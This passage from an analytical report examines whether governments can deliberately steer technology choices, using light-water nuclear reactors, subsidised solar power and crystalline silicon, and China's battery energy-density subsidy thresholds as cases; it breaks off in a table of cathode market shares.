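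Most utilities ordered light-water reactors before anyone knew how full-scale plants performed. In 1968, the largest light-water reactor that had been running for at least a year had a capacity of 200 megawatts (MW), while the reactors ordered that year had an average planned capacity of 926 MW. According to Gillespie and colleagues, utilities had ordered 70,000 MW of capacity by the time the first full-scale commercial plants started up.

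Costs then rose, contrary to a simple account of increasing returns. Plants that started construction in 1974–75 cost about 440% more in real terms than those that started in 1966–67. Some learning did take place. The economist Martin Zimmerman estimated in 1982 that completing a first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing a second cut it by a further 4%. But reactors were also becoming larger and more complex, regulators were asking for more safety equipment, and construction took much longer. Gillespie and colleagues could not separate these causes.

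So the utilities that joined the rush in the 1960s ordered reactors because they expected costs to fall, which never happened. This is still compatible with lock-in. In Arthur's model, a technology's lead makes it more attractive to each new adopter, and a belief that the leader will improve fastest has the same effect on orders as real improvement, for as long as people hold it. By 1975 that belief had collapsed, and American utilities stopped ordering reactors of any design.

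The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also helped light water, although the law was technology-neutral. It capped a plant owner's liability for an accident, and both GE and Westinghouse had told Congress that they would not sell reactors without such protection. Even on a low estimate, the cap was worth about $14 billion up to 2005, in 2010 dollars, slightly more than the AEC's known spending on civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972. Nearly all of the benefit went to light water, the one design that utilities were buying.

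### Britain, Canada and France back other designs

Britain opened Calder Hall, a gas-graphite station that also made plutonium for weapons, in October 1956, over a year before Shippingport. It then built a series of larger stations of the same type, known as Magnox after the alloy around their fuel. Lindberg notes that in those first years gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate. Opening earlier did not keep the design ahead of light water, which was meanwhile accumulating experience in submarines.

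In 1965 Britain chose the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR) over American light-water bids as the successor to Magnox. The AGR was a British design that used enriched fuel and ran at higher temperatures than Magnox. The first AGR station, Dungeness B, was due to open in 1970 but did not produce electricity until 1983. Competing industrial groups built different versions of the AGR, so lessons from one site only partly applied to the next. Britain completed 14 AGRs and exported none.

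The government's commitment to its own designs also wavered. In 1974 it turned to a home-grown heavy-water reactor, which British experts had judged in 1962 to have better development potential than light water, but it gave this up within four years. Britain's next new type of power station, Sizewell B, opened in 1995 with a pressurised-water reactor, and the large stations now under construction at Hinkley Point and Sizewell also use light water. Cowan found that the AGRs had been more reliable than other designs since the mid-1980s, but this improvement came about twenty years after Britain chose them, too late to win any orders.

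Canada's programme lasted much longer. The country had plenty of uranium but no enrichment plant, and its industry couldn't make the enormous steel vessel that a pressurised-water reactor needs. Canada's own design, CANDU, needed neither enriched uranium nor such a vessel. A federal company, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, developed the design, and Ontario Hydro, the provincial utility, bought it repeatedly. All of Canada's operating nuclear power stations use it. Canada also sold reactors to several countries, including South Korea, Romania and Argentina, and India based most of its own fleet on the design.

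Heavy-water reactors make up roughly a tenth of the world's power reactors today, a respectable share for a country of Canada's size but too small to threaten light water's lead. Sweden, France and Britain all built small heavy-water prototypes in the 1960s, the largest of 92 MW, but none built a heavy-water fleet. In 2025 Ontario itself began building a boiling-water reactor at Darlington, next to an existing CANDU station.

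France first chose gas-graphite reactors. The state's atomic energy commission had developed the design, and President Charles de Gaulle valued the independence that natural uranium offered. But Électricité de France, the state utility that had to pay for and run the plants, came to prefer light water, which it considered cheaper. In 1969, a few months after de Gaulle resigned, his successor's government dropped gas-graphite. French industry had gained some experience of pressurised water at Chooz, one of the plants built with American support under the Euratom programme. It later built nearly 60 pressurised-water reactors, at first under licence from Westinghouse.

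All three governments could decide what their own utilities built, but they could not control how fast light water improved elsewhere or how cheaply GE and Westinghouse offered it. CANDU benefited from a committed buyer that repeatedly ordered much the same design. Britain had a larger market and an earlier start, but it kept changing what it asked its industry to build.

### Whether an inferior design won

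The cost estimates of the 1950s were too rough to show whether the market settled on the wrong reactor, though Cowan's paper is often cited as proof that markets can choose the wrong technology. Theodore Stern's 1954 summary of American studies listed boiling water as the cheapest design, at 6.4 mills per kilowatt-hour, and pressurised water as nearly as cheap, at 6.8. Stern warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3, the figure for the most expensive design, might fall within the margin of error. Cowan notes that cost estimates for water reactors assumed fairly small plants, which put these reactors at a disadvantage if larger plants were cheaper per unit. Experts also tended to defend the designs they worked on. In a June 1957 debate in the trade journal *Nucleonics*, a vice president of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited argued for natural uranium and a man from Westinghouse argued for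 enriched.

Cowan's stronger evidence comes from reactors that had already run. A plant's load factor is the electricity it produces as a percentage of what it would produce at full power all the time. This matters a great deal for nuclear power because most of the cost is construction. A plant that raises its load factor from 60% to 75% produces a quarter more electricity, which lowers the construction cost per unit by 20%. In figures up to 1987, heavy-water reactors had a higher average load factor than light-water reactors. Cowan also cited Canadian cost comparisons that favoured CANDU.

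This evidence has two weaknesses. First, Cowan warned that the load factors took no account of differences in regulation. When he averaged them by country, light water looked much better, largely because of Belgium and Sweden, though it still trailed heavy water. The load factors also came from different kinds of operators. Ontario Hydro ran most of the CANDUs, whereas 31 of the 61 American utilities with nuclear plants had just one reactor each. American light-water plants have since raised their average load factor to about 90% with much the same reactors, so management probably explains a good part of the old gap. Second, the cost comparisons came from the utility that had bought CANDU and from a symposium held to discuss it.

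Gillespie and colleagues reached the opposite view of light water from the American record. Between 1955 and 1962 the AEC opened several rounds of a programme that helped utilities build demonstration plants of various types. Light-water plants proved the most economical and reliable. The rivals did badly:

- The sodium-graphite plant at Hallam, Nebraska, had equipment failures, and the AEC abandoned the design in 1964.
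- The plant at Piqua, Ohio, which used an organic liquid as coolant and moderator, started up two years late.
- The Fermi fast breeder near Detroit, a reactor meant to make more fuel than it used, partly melted down in 1966.
- Two heavy-water projects ran into delays and operating problems.

One light-water variant failed too. The Pathfinder plant, which was meant to superheat its steam inside the reactor, never entered commercial operation.

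These results are evidence against the American versions of those rivals, but weaker evidence about the designs in general, because the United States had more experience with light water before the tests. Of the 13 experimental power reactors that Gillespie and colleagues list as starting up by the end of 1957, seven used light water. The first heavy-water reactor on their full list dates from 1960 and the first gas-cooled one from 1969. The demonstration programme included a gas-cooled plant at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, but it opened in 1967, after the turnkey sales had ended. Nobody in the United States tested the kind of gas-graphite reactor that Britain was running.

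Britain's difficulties are the best argument against gas-graphite having been the better winner. The government wanted the design to succeed and gave it two decades of support and a guaranteed market, but the plants were still late and expensive. The AGR did suffer from a jump in scale and a divided industry, and light water went through a similar jump with far more customers to pay for its mistakes, but this doesn't show that more orders would have rescued the AGR.

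Cowan accepted that nobody can prove light water inferior. He defined the superior technology as the one that would bring the greatest net benefit if it were the one to survive. Measuring this would require knowing how good heavy-water or gas-graphite reactors would have become after decades of worldwide use, which nobody can know. He could only show that informed people considered light water inferior and that its rivals performed well given how little they had been used.

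The record supports only a narrower version of the popular claim. Heavy water was a sound alternative that performed at least as well as light water for many years, with a fraction of the investment. The case for gas-graphite is much weaker. Because 1950s cost estimates were so uncertain, any mistake was at most what Liebowitz and Margolis call second-degree path dependence, one that nobody could have identified with confidence at the time.

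### Attempts to leave the design

Lindberg, who sides with Cowan, draws on a later paper by Cowan and Staffan Hultén to consider three ways another design might become established: a crisis in the existing technology, regulation, and niche markets. He doubts that a crisis would help, since a loss of confidence in light water would probably end nuclear construction. Regulation is currently an obstacle because licensing rules were developed around light-water reactors, especially in countries that follow the detailed American approach. He sees more promise in niches such as off-grid power, industrial heat and waste management, where developers can gain experience with a new design before it competes in the main market.

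China's government is paying for one of these alternatives directly. The Shanghai Institute of Applied Physics runs a small experimental reactor in the Gobi desert in Gansu province. Its fuel is dissolved in molten fluoride salt, which also carries the heat away. The reactor first achieved a chain reaction in 2023. It is designed to produce 2 MW of heat and does not supply electricity. In November 2025 the institute announced that the reactor had converted thorium into uranium fuel, a process that would let China use its abundant thorium. The plan is to build a 100 MW demonstration reactor by 2035.

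The United States has chosen to support many designs at once. An executive order in May 2025 directed the Department of Energy to bring at least three new test reactors to criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026. The department initially selected 11 projects. It authorises the test reactors itself, so their developers can avoid the usual licensing by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the obstacle that Lindberg describes. Four reactors met the deadline.

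The first to reach criticality was Antares's Mark-0, on 4 June. It uses sodium in heat pipes, sealed tubes that move heat without pumps (Patel, 2026, *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality*). Valar Atomics' helium-cooled Ward 250 followed later that month. Deployable Energy's Unity, a gas-cooled reactor with water as its moderator, reached criticality on 30 June (Department of Energy, 2026). Unity belonged to a successor scheme called the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad. Aalo Atomics' test reactor came last, in the early hours of 4 July. The company's design is cooled by sodium.

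| Reactor | Coolant in the design | Power at the milestone | Next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese thorium reactor | Molten fluoride salt | Designed for 2 MW of heat | 100 MW demonstration reactor by 2035 |
| Antares Mark-0 | Sodium in heat pipes | Zero power | Sustained electricity production |
| Valar Ward 250 | Helium | Zero power | Power operation; 5 MW design |
| Deployable Energy Unity | Gas | Zero power | Tests up to full power; 1 MW electric design |
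| Aalo test reactor | Sodium | Zero power | Separate 10 MW electric reactor, planned for 2027 |

All four American reactors achieved zero-power criticality. In this state, the chain reaction sustains itself, but the core does not reach its full operating temperature and no fluid actively removes heat from it, according to World Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program* (2026). The tests therefore checked the physics of the core but provided very little information about the coolant, which was the source of trouble in *Seawolf* and Hallam.

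Much work remains. According to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for third US reactor ahead of 4 July deadline* (2026), the next steps for Unity include testing how it follows changes in demand, its inherent safety and its operation at full power, followed by licensing and commercial sale. Aalo hopes to power a data centre on its Idaho site in 2027 and to make reactors on an assembly line, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026). A single large light-water unit can supply 1,000 MW, so matching it would take 100 reactors of the size Aalo plans, or 1,000 the size of Unity.

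A design's first working reactor has been a poor guide to its later market share. The first reactor to generate electricity, in Idaho in 1951, used sodium as its coolant, but 75 years later sodium-cooled reactors supply a tiny fraction of nuclear power. Oak Ridge National Laboratory started a molten-salt reactor in 1965, but no utility ever bought one. Even light-water reactors, which had the Navy's support, took about 16 years to get from the first experimental reactors in 1953 to the start of operation at Oyster Creek.

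The new developers could plausibly avoid competing directly with large light-water reactors by starting in the kind of niche Lindberg recommends, as light water itself did. Antares is aiming first at defence and space customers, and Deployable Energy at remote communities and emergency work, where a large light-water station is no use. But the Navy ordered dozens of similar reactors from a few suppliers, while the present programme spreads its support over many designs and sets a deadline for a first chain reaction. The programme may produce more knowledge about rival designs than the 1950s did, but it isn't yet an attempt to make any one of them dominant.

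### Chosen deliberately, but for submarines

Persistence is the one of the four conditions for deliberate steering that the light-water reactor most clearly meets. The Navy's early orders and the Euratom subsidies ended decades ago, but the design still leads. The instruments were also strong. They included a large military customer, a government-owned reactor at Shippingport, and European subsidies that excluded untested rivals.

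Whether light water would have won without the naval programme is less certain. When Britain, France and Canada chose their first power reactors, none had a nuclear submarine fleet, and all three chose something other than light water. The Soviet Union built nuclear submarines early and developed pressurised-water power stations, alongside a graphite design. This fits Cowan's explanation. But the AEC was testing boiling-water technology in Idaho in 1953, separately from Rickover's submarine reactor, so American utilities would have had a light-water option without him. The naval programme probably made light water's victory much more likely, but a stronger claim is hard to support.

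The case fails as a precedent for deliberate steering because light water's early backers were not trying to decide which reactor would dominate civilian power. Rickover wanted light water to win, but as a submarine engine, and he judged it by size and reliability at sea. The officials who approved Shippingport wanted a quick demonstration of peaceful nuclear power, and light water was the most readily available design. The AEC concentrated its civilian work on light water after rival designs had failed in the demonstration programme, when light water already led.

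Canada's programme is the better example of deliberate steering. The government backed the CANDU design specifically to generate electricity, a public utility kept buying it, and Canada built no other kind of nuclear power station for half a century. However, the Canadian market was only about twenty reactors, and of the countries that bought a CANDU, only India went on to build a large fleet of its own.

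## Subsidised demand: solar power and crystalline silicon

The US Navy bought reactors because it needed them, but households and power companies bought solar panels mainly because governments paid them to. At the time, solar electricity cost far more than electricity from coal or gas. Panels are now so cheap that people often cite solar power as proof that a government can make a technology win.

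Solar power was competing with other ways of generating electricity, and crystalline silicon was competing with thin film inside the solar industry. Strong evidence shows that policy changed the first contest. Silicon won the second almost completely, but the big subsidy schemes did not name it, and it had advantages of its own.

### The learning curve

A learning curve describes how a technology's unit cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production, meaning everything that manufacturers have made so far. The usual formula is

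C = C₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−b).

C₀ and Q₀ are the cost and cumulative production at the start, C and Q are their later values, and b sets the steepness of the curve. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%.

Solar modules (finished panels) have had a learning rate of about 20% since the 1970s, according to earlier research that Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, cite. They put the cost of a typical silicon module at $29.07 per watt of capacity in 1980 and $1.08 in 2012, both in 2015 dollars. The number of doublings, n, that would produce this fall satisfies

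0.8^n = 1.08/29.07 ≈ 0.037, so n = ln(0.037)/ln(0.8) ≈ 14.8.

A 20% learning rate therefore implies about 15 doublings, or growth in cumulative production of roughly 28,000 times.

Recent estimates are higher. ITRPV (2026), an industry roadmap from the German engineering association VDMA, puts the rate at 26% for 1976 to 2025, and *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) gives 26.7%. Both use prices, which also depend on profit margins. At 26%, the fall from $29.07 to $1.08 takes only about 11 doublings, or a roughly 2,000-fold increase in cumulative production. A modest difference in the learning rate therefore greatly changes how much production somebody has to pay for.

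The first doublings are also much cheaper than later ones, so a programme that would be trivial today could move the whole industry down the learning curve in 1980. Doubling cumulative production from 100 MW takes another 100 MW. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had shipped 3,178 gigawatts (GW), according to ITRPV, and doubling that will take about four and a half years at the current rate of sales.

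### What made modules cheaper

A learning curve doesn't show why costs fell. More production may reduce costs, but lower costs also increase sales, and research can do both. Kavlak and colleagues therefore started from the engineering of the module:

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) / (power per module × yield).

Yield is the share of output that is free of faults. Factory costs cover labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment. In the model, a plant with ten times the output has factory costs per module about 46% lower.

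Dividing the credit among these variables is difficult because they multiply one another. Suppose the silicon in a module costs $4, and then the amount of silicon and its price both halve, cutting the cost to $1. If the amount falls first, it appears to save $2 and the price only $1. If the price falls first, the savings are reversed. Kavlak and colleagues' method credits each with $1.50. It multiplies a kind of average cost over the period by the logarithm of the factor by which each variable changed. For example, module efficiency, the share of sunlight turned into electricity, rose from 8% to 13% between 1980 and 2001. The average cost was about $12.3 per watt and ln(13/8) is 0.49, so better efficiency accounted for about $6 of the $25 fall in cost per watt.

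The full results, as percentages of the fall in each period, are:

| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module efficiency | 24 | 12 | 23 |
| Cost of materials other than silicon | 22 | 14 | 21 |
| Price of silicon | 18 | 3 | 16 |
| Amount of silicon used | 15 | 8 | 14 |
| Larger wafers | 11 | 16 | 11 |
| Larger plants | 8 | 36 | 11 |
| Yield | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Other changes in factory costs | −5 | 4 | −4 |

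Kavlak and colleagues then assigned each change to a broader process. Public and private research accounts for 59% of the fall in cost from 1980 to 2012, economies of scale for 22%, and learning by doing, in the narrow sense of small improvements from routine production, for 7%. Most of the fall that a learning curve describes therefore came from research and bigger factories.

They also estimate that policies which created a market for solar power, such as subsidies for buyers, caused about 60% of the fall. This figure overlaps with the others because it is the sum of all the economies of scale, all the learning by doing and half of the research. It assumes that companies did half of the research, and did it because there was a market. If private research had achieved nothing, the figure would be about 30%. The calculation also attributes the whole market to policy, although some buyers,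 such as operators of remote telecommunications stations, wanted panels without a subsidy.

The figures for the whole period mostly reflect the years before 2001, when $24.99 of the $27.99 fall took place. But proportional change matters more for competing with coal, and about 40% of the proportional decline came after 2001. Subsidies were largest in those years, when building bigger plants was the main source of savings.

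### From American orders to Chinese factories

Silicon solar cells date from the 1950s, and satellites were their first important market. In 1975, after the oil crisis, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California began a federal project to make solar panels affordable for use on the ground. The project paid for research on manufacturing and bought successive batches of modules, with stricter specifications each time. It was originally called the Low-Cost Silicon Solar Array Project, so it did choose silicon, though other federal money went to thin film. Federal support for solar power shrank sharply in the early 1980s.

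Japan had meanwhile started its Sunshine programme of energy research in 1974, and from 1994 it subsidised residential rooftop solar systems. *The two faces of market support* (Hoppmann, Peters and colleagues, 2013) reports that Japan remained the largest solar market until 2004.

Germany then took over with a feed-in tariff, which guarantees the owner of a solar system a fixed price for each unit of electricity. It passed its Renewable Energy Sources Act in 2000, and a 2004 amendment set off a surge in installations. In 2010 Germany installed 7,408 MW, 45% of the world total, despite its modest sunshine. China installed 520 MW that year. Germany spent around 40 times as much on deployment subsidies as on direct public support for research.

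Chinese companies supplied much of this European demand. *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, rejects the common view that Beijing planned the industry's rise. Until the financial crisis of 2009, local governments supported manufacturers who sold mainly abroad. When European governments cut their subsidies, the central government created a home market to rescue an industry that had become too large to abandon. China now makes 86% of the world's modules, according to *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications* (2025), from the International Energy Agency's solar programme, IEA PVPS.

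Each government had its own reasons for subsidising solar power, and none planned this sequence. But each new buyer benefited from cost reductions that earlier buyers had funded, and when one country withdrew its support, another was usually increasing its own.

### Whether the subsidies caused the fall

The timing fits the claim that subsidies made solar power cheap, but governments also subsidise a technology more readily as it gets cheaper. Two economic studies estimate what would have happened without the subsidies.

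In *Demanding Innovation*, Gerarden (2022) modelled 15 makers of silicon panels from 2010 to 2015. The firms in the model decide how much to sell and whether to invest in more efficient panels, which need less material per watt. Gerarden estimated the cost of such investments from how often real firms made them, then simulated the market without subsidies for buyers.

Without subsidies, people would have installed 49 panels for every 100 they actually installed if the technology had stayed the same. The number falls to 22 if firms would also have innovated less. An evaluation that ignores innovation therefore misses a large part of the effect. Of the extra installations that resulted from innovation induced by German subsidies, 86% were outside Germany. The link between efficiency and cost is the weak point, since Gerarden estimates that better efficiency explains anywhere from 3% to 32%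 of the fall in production costs in those years.

In *Ray of Hope?*, Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025) studied subsidies to producers as well. They read Chinese regulations and found 78 solar subsidy policies in 43 of 358 cities between 2007 and 2020. Hefei, for instance, paid 12% of the cost of new production lines, while Beijing offered 1 yuan per watt for solar projects. They grouped cities by the year they introduced a subsidy and compared each group with cities that never had one, weighting the latter to match the group's trend before the subsidy. They estimated the effect from the gap that followed.

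Patenting by solar firms rose by about 64% in the subsidised cities, from an average of 13.1 patents a year to 21.5. The number of firms, their revenue and their exports also rose. Production subsidies had large effects, as did packages that added money for innovation. Subsidies for installing panels had no significant effect on the local industry.

This last result is weak evidence against the German approach, because comparing cities can't detect a benefit that goes to manufacturers elsewhere. A buyer in Beijing can order panels from a factory in another province, and Gerarden found that a subsidy in one country leads international firms to innovate more. To estimate the national effect, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues built a model in which firms also take business and ideas from one another. In the model, the city policies account for half of the fall in solar prices and bring Chinese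 citizens $1.65 in benefits for every $1 of subsidy, before counting the environmental gains.

This half can't be added to the 60% from Kavlak and colleagues, because the periods differ and the policies depended on each other. Chinese cities subsidised factories whose customers were often collecting a subsidy in Europe. But the studies use quite different methods, and all find that without government support the industry would have been much smaller or its panels much more expensive.

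Solar power seems likely to keep its position without subsidies, and so to meet the persistence condition. The effects in Chinese cities lasted at least 13 years, but most of those cities still had a subsidy at the end, so this doesn't show what happens without one. Prices are better evidence. A module cost about 9 cents per watt at the end of 2025, and Philipps and Warmuth rank solar and wind plants as the cheapest way to generate electricity, even with batteries. China phased out its feed-in tariffs for new projects on 1 June 2025, and Columbia Business School considers solar power able to compete without subsidies in suitably organised energy markets.

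### How fast growth favoured silicon

Makers of crystalline silicon cells cut thin wafers from blocks of purified silicon. Thin-film makers deposit another semiconductor, or a different form of silicon, directly on the panel's backing. This method uses far less material and suits automation, but the panels have generally been less efficient. Work on thin film for large-scale electricity began only in the mid-1970s, two decades after silicon cells.

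A feed-in tariff pays for electricity regardless of the type of solar panel that generates it. To examine how this affected manufacturers' research, Hoppmann and colleagues interviewed 24 managers at nine companies in Europe, the United States, China and Japan, and 16 other experts, including investors and policymakers. Five of the companies concentrated on silicon, while the other four were developing thin film or newer designs such as organic cells. The questions covered 2004 to 2010, when the world's solar capacity grew by an average of 57% a year.

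Hoppmann and colleagues found that the subsidised boom in solar power increased research on new designs in absolute terms, whereas earlier work on wind power had suggested that such a boom might reduce it. Silicon producers spent part of their new income on research, and most of those in the sample used some of it to explore alternatives. Start-ups had little to sell, but a growing market attracted the venture capital that paid for their laboratories.

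However, established firms increased their spending on production much faster. Among 25 listed silicon manufacturers, research fell from an average of 5.1% of sales in 2005 to 1.5% in 2010. At those rates, a firm whose sales grew tenfold would have tripled its research budget while production took a growing share of its attention. The managers gave three reasons:

- Profits were so high that firms felt little pressure to improve the product.
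- Skilled staff were scarce, and companies moved people from research to building factories.
- Equipment suppliers began to sell complete production lines, so a firm could expand quickly without developing its own process.

Start-ups with less mature designs couldn't respond in the same way, because many had no product ready to sell. Meanwhile, silicon's costs kept falling, and start-ups needed increasingly large plants to compete. One manager recalled that a 20 MW pilot plant had once been enough, but 100 MW now seemed reasonable. An investor put the cost of expanding capacity at over €100 million. Most venture funds managed €100–200 million and typically put about 5% into any one company, which is at most €10 million.

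In 2010 silicon had 86% of the market and thin film 13%. The latest figures from ITRPV are about 98% and 2%. Thin-film sales have still grown. The largest producer, the American company First Solar, shipped 18 GW in 2025, helped by US support for domestic manufacturing, according to Enerdata's *Global Solar PV Market Trends 2026* (2026). That is about eight times what all thin-film makers sold in 2010, but the whole market grew more than fortyfold.

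These interviews are good evidence of how managers saw their choices but weaker evidence about the outcome. Hoppmann and colleagues, who present their findings as propositions to test, chose the nine companies for variety rather than at random, and they couldn't observe what would have happened if the market had grown more slowly. The studies of prices don't fill this gap. Gerarden's model contains only silicon producers, so removing the subsidies from it can't show how thin film would have done.

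### Silicon's own advantages

Silicon might have won without the subsidies. It was the leading design before the German boom, its panels were more efficient, and it benefited from the much larger computer chip industry, which had already worked out how to grow silicon crystals and slice them. Until the mid-2000s, solar firms used wafers and silicon that chip makers had rejected. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that up to 23% of the fall in module costs from 1980 to 2012 came from developments outside the solar industry. Thin-film makers had no comparable industry to learn from.

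Cheaper polysilicon, the purified raw material, is another possible explanation. In 2015 dollars, its price fell from $126 per kilogram in 1980 to $36 in 2001 and $26 in 2012. But a shortage between about 2005 and 2008 raised prices sharply, and investors turned to thin film. One silicon manager told Hoppmann and colleagues that high prices had distorted silicon's potential until 2009. Then new polysilicon plants opened, and thin film lost its opportunity. Silicon producers also became less vulnerable to price rises. In 2001 the silicon in a module cost $0.56 per watt, so a fivefold price rise would have added $2.24 to a module cost of $4.08 per watt. By 2012 producers used so little silicon that a fivefold rise would have added only about $0.56.

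The price of polysilicon explains much of the timing, including why thin film still had 13% of the market in 2010, but subsidies also affected that price. Solar manufacturers overtook chip makers as buyers of polysilicon around 2006, and by 2012 they used about 90% of it. Subsidised demand first caused the shortage and then paid for the plants that ended it. Silicon was cheap in 2001 because of the chip industry, but by 2012 its low price was largely due to the solar market.

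The most plausible account combines these explanations. Silicon started ahead for reasons that had little to do with deployment subsidies, and the subsidies then enlarged the market so quickly that silicon's advantage grew. This fits Arthur's model of increasing returns, but it doesn't mean that thin film would have won under a different policy. No evidence shows that thin film would have become cheaper than 9 cents per watt.

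Silicon cells have continued to change while dominating the market. TOPCon, a newer type of silicon cell, went from 30% to 70% of the market in 2024, according to IEA PVPS. Perovskite, the most promising new material, may enter the market as an extra layer on ordinary silicon cells that captures more of the sunlight. ITRPV expects mass production of these tandem cells around 2027, but warns that completely new technologies will struggle unless they promise a lower cost per watt from the start.

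### The dispute over technology-neutral subsidies

Germany set a separate, higher tariff for solar power, which protected it from competition with cheaper wind power. Silicon and thin-film solar received the same tariff, so they competed with each other. Economists disagree about whether a government should vary its support by technology in this way.

*Can Technology-Specific Deployment Policies Be Cost-Effective?* (Lehmann and Söderholm, 2016) begins with the case for neutrality, assuming that a government wants a given amount of renewable electricity at the lowest total cost. Wind and solar power both get more expensive as developers use up the best sites, so the mix is cheapest when the last unit of wind power costs the same as the last unit of solar. A single subsidy for both produces this mix without the government having to know either technology's costs.

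In an invented example, the target is 100 units, and the cheapest mix is 70 of wind and 30 of solar, with the last unit of each costing 75. If the government favours solar and gets 60 of wind and 40 of solar, the last unit of wind costs 70 and the last unit of solar costs 80. The waste is half of the 10 units shifted times the cost difference of 10, or 50. If it favours solar more strongly and gets 50 of each, the waste is 200. A small error therefore wastes little, but doubling the error quadruples the waste. Officials may also know too little to set separate support rates well, and each industry will lobby for a higher one. The European Commission and German advisory bodies have recommended technology-neutral support on grounds of cost.

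Lehmann and Söderholm reply that the argument assumes away the main reasons for subsidising a new technology. Producing a unit today makes later units cheaper, but competitors get part of the benefit through departing staff, conferences and copying. In their model, the right subsidy for early production is

δ × (1 − ρ) × L.

L is the future saving from one more unit today, ρ is the share of that saving the producer keeps, and δ discounts future savings to their present value. If δ is 0.9, a new technology with a saving of 10, of which the producer keeps 40%, warrants a subsidy of 5.4. A mature one with a saving of 4, of which the producer keeps 80%, warrants 0.72. No single rate suits both. Risk can also justify different rates, because private investors demand higher returns from unfamiliar technologies.

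Path dependence adds a further argument. If building more wind power today makes it more expensive to switch to solar later, because skills, equipment and rules have become specialised, wind developers impose a cost that they don't pay. In the model, this cost is a reason to reduce the subsidy, and in Lehmann and Söderholm's example the reduction is larger for the technology that is ahead. Two patent studies that they cite support the general concern, finding that neutral policies mostly encouraged innovation in technologies close to the market, such as wind power, while solar power needed support of its own.

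Their model compares wind with solar, but the reasoning also applies to silicon and thin film if learning, spillovers and risk differ between those designs. Support that is neutral in its wording then favours whichever design is cheapest at the time, because that design gets most of the money and the experience that comes with it. Neutral support can still be a good choice, because it speeds up the leading design at the lowest cost if that design also has the best prospects.

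Hoppmann and colleagues suggest three ways governments could help rivals to crystalline silicon stay in the market. They could hold market growth below extreme rates, which one manager put at 40% a year, pay higher tariffs for promising but immature designs, or combine deployment subsidies with more support for research and start-ups. But six years of growth at 40% instead of 57% would have left the world with about half as much solar capacity.

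Higher tariffs for a particular design avoid that problem, but to set them the government has to forecast the design's learning rate. For example, a new design might cost 30 cents per watt after its first gigawatt, while silicon stays at 9 cents. If the new design's learning rate is 20%, it matches silicon's cost after about 42 GW of cumulative production, and covering the difference until then takes about $1.4 billion. If the rate is 10%, it needs about 2,750 GW and $44 billion, and silicon would certainly get cheaper in that time.

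## Performance thresholds: batteries and electric vehicles

Officials who set a performance threshold do not have to forecast the cost of each design, because they only choose a figure that products must reach. But if only one design can reach it, the rule favours that design as strongly as if officials had named it. China's subsidies for electric cars favoured one battery chemistry in this way from 2017. California had earlier required carmakers to sell cars without exhaust emissions, at a time when only battery cars qualified.

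### China's energy-density rules

The cost and performance of a lithium-ion battery depend largely on the material of its cathode, one of the two electrodes that lithium ions move between. Most electric cars use one of two kinds of cathode. Lithium iron phosphate is cheap and relatively resistant to fire. Nickel-based cathodes, usually a mixture of nickel, cobalt and manganese, cost more but have a higher energy density (energy stored per kilogram). IHS Markit puts the energy density of iron phosphate at less than two-thirds that of the nickel-based cells Tesla was using.

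China's first electric vehicles mostly used iron phosphate batteries. The country's patent office invalidated the core iron phosphate patents of Hydro-Québec and other holders in May 2011, and domestic battery makers then expanded quickly, according to *Why China Succeeds* (2026). The central government began subsidising electric vehicles in 2009 (ICCT, 2019). At first the subsidies did not depend on a battery's energy density.

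That changed with the Chinese government's *新能源汽车推广补贴方案及产品技术要求* (2016), the subsidy scheme for 2017. It set a minimum energy density for the whole battery pack, in watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg), and paid 10% more for cars above a second threshold. The 2018 scheme, set out in the Beijing Municipal Government's *新能源汽车推广补贴方案及产品技术要求*, was much steeper. The Beijing Municipal Government also published the 2019 rules, and its *2020年新能源汽车推广补贴方案及产品技术要求* kept their density thresholds.

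| Year | Minimum density (Wh/kg) | Multipliers for battery cars | Highest base subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 90 | 1 from 90; 1.1 above 120 | ¥44,000 |
| 2018 | 105 | 0.6 from 105; 1 from 120; 1.1 from 140; 1.2 from 160 | ¥50,000 |
| 2019 | 125 | 0.8 from 125; 0.9 from 140; 1 from 160 | ¥25,000 |
| 2020 | 125 | As in 2019 | ¥22,500 |

The base subsidy depended on how far the car could travel on one charge, and from 2018 a further multiplier rewarded energy efficiency, so a heavy battery could cost a carmaker money in several ways. According to CRU's *New year present for OEMs*, the iron phosphate pack in the e6, a popular model from the Chinese carmaker BYD, had an energy density of 87 Wh/kg, slightly below even the first minimum.

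None of these schemes specifies a preferred cathode. Officials wanted better batteries, and a 2017 planning document that DieselNet summarises set a goal of 260 Wh/kg for battery systems by 2020. China Daily's *Subsidies to encourage better battery tech* (2017) quotes an observer who saw the density requirement as protection against subsidy fraud, then a serious problem. Officials knew the chemistries differed, since they kept nickel-based batteries out of buses because of the fire risk. But the evidence of their intent concerns performance, and none of it suggests a plan to drive out iron phosphate.

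### To nickel and back

The market changed quickly. The table shows each chemistry's share of the battery capacity installed in Chinese vehicles, except for 2021, where the figures are shares of battery output.

| Period | Nickel-based | Iron phosphate |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 23 | about 70 |
| 2017 | 44 | about 50 |
| 2018 | 58 | 39 |
| 2019 | about 65 | about 33 |
| 2020 | 61 | 38 |
| 2021 (output) | 43 | 57 |
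| October 2022 | 35 | 64 |
| 2024 | about 25 | about 75 |
| 2025 | about 19 | 81 |
| May 2026 | about 19 | 81 |

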